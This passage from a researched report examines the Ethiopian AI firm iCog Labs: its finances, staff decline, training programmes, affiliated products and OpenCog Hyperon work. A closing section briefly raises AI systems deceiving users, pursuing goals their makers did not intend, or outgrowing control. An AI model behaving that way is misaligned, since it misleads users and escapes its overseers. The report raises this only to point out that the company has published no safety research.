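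The project produced a working prototype. In 2018, Undark published a photograph of schoolchildren learning to count with it, and described YaNetu as an Amharic-speaking teacher that used the same software as Sophia. In November 2015, Getnet was still looking for money to distribute iCog's tablets, so Worth's report that year that they were already in Ethiopian villages was probably a mistake. There is no sign that YaNetu went on general sale or into regular use in schools. In January 2026, Tsegaye told Addis Fortune that iCog still had no product of its own.

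### How big had the business become by 2018?

In November 2015, Wuilbercq reported that iCog's turnover was almost €140,000 (about $150,000) a year, the only turnover figure from this period. Worth had reported 25 engineers that August, which suggests a turnover of about €5,600 a year per engineer, or roughly $500 a month.

This is only a rough guide, because the two figures may describe different months and the 25 may include part-time staff. If all ten YaNetu programmers were among the 25, only 15 people were left to earn money from clients, which would raise the figure to about €9,300 each. Turnover is also not profit. At an average wage of $150 a month, in the middle of Goertzel's range for 2012, 25 engineers would have cost $45,000 a year and left plenty for research. At the $750 a month implied by the YaNetu campaign, they would have cost $225,000, far more than the company earned.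 The true cost was presumably in between, but higher wages could quickly use up the money for research.

Power cuts, servers in Germany and an expensive internet connection added to iCog's costs, and the government did little to help. In February 2015, the deputy minister of science and technology, Getahun Mekuria, assured Goertzel and other visitors that "financial aid will not be an issue", as Tsegay reported. Nine months later iCog was receiving no state support, although Ethiopia had invested €87 million in a technology park. Getahun was minister by the time the robot Sophia came to Addis Ababa, and he promoted its appearance at a government technology fair.

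iCog grew anyway. In 2014, OpenCog described the Addis Ababa lab as having a staff of five. Undark reported in May 2018 that the team had multiplied 20-fold in five years, which would mean about 80 people if it started from the original four programmers. The Ethiojobs profile, from about the same time, gives 21 full-time programmers and engineers and more than 30 part-time junior programmers. The larger number may include interns and people who ran iCog's training programmes.

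Most of the growth after 2015 therefore seems to have come from part-time and junior staff. They would have suited a business with irregular contract work, but experienced engineers had to supervise them. iCog may have had no more of these engineers working full-time in 2018 than in 2015.

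## How has the company changed since its peak, and where does it stand in 2026?

Most of iCog's paying clients were abroad, so Ethiopians were more likely to encounter the company through its teaching. By 2018 it ran three training programmes: iCog Makers for university students, Anyone Can Code for schoolchildren, and Solve IT, a competition for young inventors.

### Robot football, coding classes and Solve IT

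Makers taught AI through robot football. In its Ethiojobs profile, the company says it first held workshops at the universities, which then bought small humanoid robots. Students had three months to program the robots before their teams played three-a-side matches without remote control. The teams all used the same kind of robot, so they competed mainly on software.

The first tournament took place at the Ministry of Science and Technology on 3 March 2017, with three teams from Mekelle University and one from Addis Ababa University. Alemu (2017), who watched it for the company's magazine, reports that nobody scored in open play. The robots sent their camera images over Wi-Fi, and interference left two teams' robots unable to see. Both teams lost their matches. The final went to penalties. Each side scored two, and the crowd argued over whether another ball had crossed the line. Then it got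 too dark for the robots' cameras, and the match ended in a draw.

The robots improved a little. Mekelle won the second tournament 2–0 that July, and iCog Labs (2018) announced five teams for the third, including one each from Kenya and Nigeria. The fourth tournament, in August 2019, drew only three of the four expected teams, and the University of Gondar won. Michael, writing for the company, said a fifth was coming, but there is no sign that it took place. iCog had signed agreements with more than 21 Ethiopian universities by about 2018, and We Are Tech Africa put the total at 36 universities in 2022, but few of them seem to have fielded a team.

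Getnet launched the Anyone Can Code academy with Betelhem Dessie, a programmer who had worked for a government security agency at the age of nine or ten. By about 2018 the programme had given free training to more than 1,500 high-school students in Addis Ababa and Bahir Dar, with help from the US Embassy and others. The academy itself had taught only a dozen children under ten in three months, using Scratch, a simple programming language. By May 2020 the programme took children aged 8 to 18 and charged those from private schools a fee, according to *Time to do wonders on the web, says a young software developer* (Mulatu, 2020).

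Solve IT had the most outside funding. It offered people aged 18 to 28 training, mentors and a chance to win a cash prize for an invention that addressed a local problem. iCog Labs' *Official Solve IT Rules* lists the US State Department, the US Embassy, Humanity+ and iCog itself as sponsors of the first round, in 2018. That round covered nine cities and ended with a show of 31 projects. Japan's aid agency, JICA, joined for the 2019 round.

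That second round was the largest on record. Addis Standard (2019) reported nearly 2,000 applications from 15 cities, 63 finished products and services, and 112 finalists. Melkamu Taddese and Memberu Zeleke won 100,000 birr for a low-cost 3D printer. The runners-up built a machine that turned plastic waste into fuel, and third place went to a device that monitored contractions during labour and controlled the drug drip accordingly.

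TechAfrica News (2020) listed two Ethiopian federal agencies among the competition's 2020 sponsors, a rare case of government support for something iCog ran. The announcement came in March, as the pandemic was beginning, and it is unclear whether that round was completed. By 2023 the competition was down to six cities and 12 finalist projects, although it still drew more than 2,000 registrations. Ethiopia's Dashen Bank provided 1 million birr for the top four teams. The winner was a machine for detecting and treating bone infections, according to Addis Fortune's *Medical Entrepreneurs Victorious in Tech Competition* (2023).

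### How many people did the programmes reach?

The reported number of people reached by Betelhem's programmes has risen steadily. An article by Lewton, reposted by iCog Labs, credited the programmes with teaching 20,000 children to code. The figure was 26,000 children and young adults in March 2024, and 36,000 people in 17 cities by April 2025. These numbers probably all come from the organisers, and none comes with a definition of "reached", so someone who attended one free workshop may count the same as someone who took a course for months.

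allAfrica (2023) reported that the Solve IT competition had reached over 3,700 young people since it started, yet the 2019 and 2023 rounds alone had about 4,000 registrations. The two figures must measure different things, and the lower one may cover only those who received training.

There is much less evidence of what these people did next. The reports on Solve IT describe prototypes and prizes, but not sales or lasting companies. JICA promised the 2019 entrants an accelerator with training overseas, but neither JICA nor iCog seems to have published a report on how they fared. In Malala Fund's *Coder by age 10, software developer by 19*, Betelhem said that girls were excited to learn coding and robotics but would not be able to apply the skills after high school.

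### How Anyone Can Code became iCog

Anyone Can Code started as an initiative in 2016 and became a company in 2020, according to Koba's *Ethiopia* (2024), a profile of the company's co-founder and chief executive, Betelhem. It later took over Solve IT. The company was first called iCog Anyone Can Code, or iCog-ACC, and now goes by iCog, so it is easily confused with iCog Labs, where Betelhem was also a senior consultant.

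Koba calls the newer company a subsidiary of iCog Labs, which would normally mean that iCog Labs controls it. Humeau (2025), in *AI in Ethiopia*, a report for the mobile operators' association GSMA, calls it an affiliate, which could mean a looser connection. Neither source gives the shareholdings. "Affiliate" is the safer word because it comes from the more recent source and fits either arrangement.

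Besides teaching, the affiliate advises organisations on AI and has built Leyu, a platform where people record speech in Ethiopian languages so that developers can train AI models on it. Leyu is one of the main case studies in Humeau's report. The report is not an independent assessment of the platform, because Humeau drew on preliminary research by iCog and thanks Betelhem for her help.

### From 154 employees to 55

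iCog Labs itself was shrinking in these years. In January 2026, Addis Fortune reported that it had reached its peak before the pandemic, mainly through outsourcing, and that its staff had since fallen from 154 to 55. It had also lost half its freelancers and had four active projects.

A fall of 64 per cent is severe, but the starting figure of 154 is puzzling. In about 2018 the company had claimed just over 50 programmers and engineers, most of them part-time. Either it tripled in size in roughly two years, or the 154 also includes people such as trainers and administrators. If it does, some of the fall may reflect a change in who was counted. Anyone Can Code became a separate company in 2020, and some of the 40 trainers and mentors it had by 2024 may once have been on the iCog Labs payroll. That could not explain the whole loss of 99 people, or any of the loss of freelancers.

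The pandemic did lasting damage to iCog because it got foreign clients used to remote work. Before, they had needed iCog to find programmers in Addis Ababa, train them and vouch for their work, and iCog kept part of the fee. Afterward, they could hire the same people directly. When they did, the client saved iCog's share, the programmer could earn more, and iCog lost both a customer and a skilled employee. iCog also had less reason to train replacements, since the best of them could leave the same way.

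Hruy Tsegaye, by then a product manager at iCog Labs, told Addis Fortune that freelancers now charged $25 an hour even though demand was low. That comes to $4,000 for a 160-hour month. Goertzel had reported salaries of $100 to $200 a month in 2012, so the price of a month's work seems to have risen 20 to 40 times.

The real increase in earnings was smaller. Freelancers are paid only for the hours they sell, and they cover their own equipment, internet connection, holidays and time between contracts. Someone who sells half a month's hours earns $2,000 before these costs. The $25 rate is also for specialists in 2026, while Goertzel was mostly describing general programmers 14 years earlier. Even so, it is hard to see how iCog could still compete mainly on price.

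AI is a further threat to this kind of business. Addis Fortune cited industry experts who thought AI might be able to code independently within five years. That forecast already looks too slow, because AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. AI may help iCog's 55 people do more, but it also makes it easier for their clients to do the work without them.

### The turn to the domestic market

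Tsegaye planned to build a product that the company could sell repeatedly. "Despite our reputation, we don't have our own product," he said, adding that building one would be the next move. iCog was also turning from foreign clients towards Ethiopian ones, though it was still reviewing its strategy.

Addis Fortune describes three projects. One counters misinformation by checking claims, rating sources and following how information spreads. Another tracks people's movements, meals and other habits to predict illness. The third, for NuNet, a company based in Belgium, lets people rent out unused computing power on their computers and phones. So at least one of the four active projects was still outsourced work for a foreign client.

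Ethiopia is a difficult market to turn to. Only about 35 per cent of the population had internet access in 2024, and Humeau found that the state dominated AI development. The government's Artificial Intelligence Institute builds its own systems for courts and medical diagnosis, work that a private company might otherwise have won.

There is some demand, especially for software in local languages. Addis AI, a start-up with no apparent link to iCog's early namesake, offers an Amharic assistant that has attracted 95,000 users. Hassab AI, which turns Amharic and other Ethiopian languages into text, had five large clients and ten staff. iCog had worked on Amharic speech years earlier, but these newer, smaller firms were the ones with products on the market.

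### Two hundred experts and an office in Dubai

iCog Labs describes itself very differently on its website, where in November 2026 it claimed more than 200 experts, locations in Dubai and Addis Ababa, and a range of products in development.

The company does not say who the experts are. If it still had about 55 employees, at least 145 of the experts must be from outside its staff. Some could be the affiliate's 40 trainers, but the rest would have to be freelancers, researchers at partner organisations or perhaps former staff. iCog could also have hired rapidly after January, but nearly quadrupling its staff in ten months would be surprising for a company with four projects. The figure of 55 is the better guide to its size, because it refers to employees and appeared in an article for which a senior member of staff gave an interview.

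iCog Labs probably added its Dubai address after July 2022, when We Are Tech Africa listed only Addis Ababa. The company's older "About us" page also lists only Addis Ababa. A Dubai address might make it easier to do business with foreign clients, given Tsegaye's complaints in 2018 about Ethiopia's financial rules, but the company does not explain the change or say how many people work in Dubai.

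### Who owns Rejuve.Bio, Mindplex and Qwestor?

iCog's website presents three products, and at least two of them belong to other organisations.

Rejuve.Bio, the trading name of Rejuve Biotech Inc. in Orange, California, looks for treatments for ageing, partly by studying fruit flies bred to live unusually long. Goertzel is its chief AI scientist, and Michael Duncan, whose work on the genes of supercentenarians used MOSES, is its chief science officer, according to the crowdfunding site Netcapital. Rejuve.Bio's software connects data about genes, their variants and human traits in one large network. A researcher can ask how a variant might cause a trait, and the program looks for a chain of links and explains it in ordinary language. iCog did similar work for Stevia First and on MOZI, so its engineers may well have built parts of the software.

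Rejuve.Bio is unlikely to be a rich client. In 2024 it offered shares to the public at a price that would have valued it at about $45 million had it raised the maximum. Rejuve Biotech's *Form C-AR* (2026), its annual report for 2025, shows six employees, no revenue and $136,092 in cash. At $4,000 a month each, that cash would pay fewer than three freelancers for a year, with nothing left for laboratory work.

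Mindplex, an online magazine and developer of AI tools for the media, calls itself a SingularityNET spin-off in its white paper. Its chief executive and co-founder is Hruy Tsegaye, who said that iCog had no product of its own. His statement makes sense if iCog's engineers work on Mindplex but iCog does not own it.

Qwestor is the only one of the three without an obvious outside owner. It is a research assistant that finds documents, keeps a record of earlier work and draws conclusions from the evidence using a logic that allows for uncertainty. It could be the product Tsegaye had promised, but there is no sign yet of paying customers.

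### What SingularityNET's finances mean for iCog

SingularityNET is behind Mindplex and the original Rejuve project, and iCog names it first among its partners. SingularityNET's ability to pay therefore matters to iCog, and depends partly on the price of a digital currency. In 2024, SingularityNET joined an alliance with a shared token, usually called FET. The token fell from $3.47 in March 2024 to about $0.21 in May 2026, according to Crypto AI Tracker's *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance*, an anonymous web page. Datawallet's *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (ASI)* gives no exact figure but also puts the token far below its 2024 peak.

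An organisation that keeps its savings in such a token can buy much less when the price drops. A month of a freelancer's time at $25 an hour would have cost about 1,150 tokens at the peak and about 19,000 in May 2026.

Some of SingularityNET's programmes were already short of money in 2025. SingularityNET Ambassadors' *Week 40* (2025), the minutes of its volunteer community, mentions "funding challenges due to low token prices" and a group whose quarterly budget had been halved to $400. Such small sums are weak evidence about the engineering budget. SingularityNET released new software that November, so development had not stopped. Neither partner has published what SingularityNET pays iCog, but a long slump in the token's price would probably mean fewer or smaller contracts.

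### The work on OpenCog Hyperon

iCog still works towards AGI through OpenCog Hyperon, the redesigned OpenCog. Developers write Hyperon's programs in a language called MeTTa, and the programs can be stored in the Atomspace alongside the knowledge they use. One part of the system can then examine or change another. iCog lists three Hyperon projects.

The first is a version of MOSES for the new system. The programs it evolves are written in MeTTa, which should make them easier for the rest of Hyperon to use.

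OpenPsi gives a system something like motives. It follows a theory by the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner, in which behaviour comes from a set of needs. A robot might need energy, company and a reasonable understanding of its surroundings. As its battery runs down, the need for energy becomes more urgent, until finding a charger matters more than continuing a conversation. In this theory, emotions are changes in how the system thinks and acts, such as paying closer attention or being harder to distract.

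The Pattern Miner searches the Atomspace for patterns that are common or surprising. Suppose that 10 per cent of the genes in a database affect sleep and 10 per cent affect lifespan. If the two were unrelated, about 1 per cent would affect both. If the real figure were 5 per cent, the overlap would be worth investigating, even though a search for the most common patterns might miss it. The current phase of the work is useful engineering but does not introduce a new method. iCog Labs' *Hyperon Pattern Miner* describes it as a direct conversion of the older program that keeps its algorithms.

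### Is there any safety research?

iCog says it develops "safe, beneficial AI systems". Its projects give some support to the second adjective, since better medicine and less misinformation would benefit people if the software worked. There is little to support the first. The company does not appear to have published any safety research, such as tests of whether its systems deceive users or pursue goals their makers did not intend.

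OpenPsi comes closest to safety work, because a system's motives largely determine whether it is safe. But iCog describes it as a way of connecting motivation, emotion and decisions, and does not explain how to choose motives that are acceptable to people or how to keep those motives from changing. The wider Hyperon project has another motivational framework, MetaMo, whose stated aims include "ethical alignment", but there is no evidence that iCog works on it.

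In its Ethiojobs profile, iCog said it wanted to be at the forefront of an "intelligence explosion", perhaps even before the 2040s. Because it expects machines to surpass people and hopes to help build them, it has more reason than an ordinary software contractor to explain how it would keep them under control.
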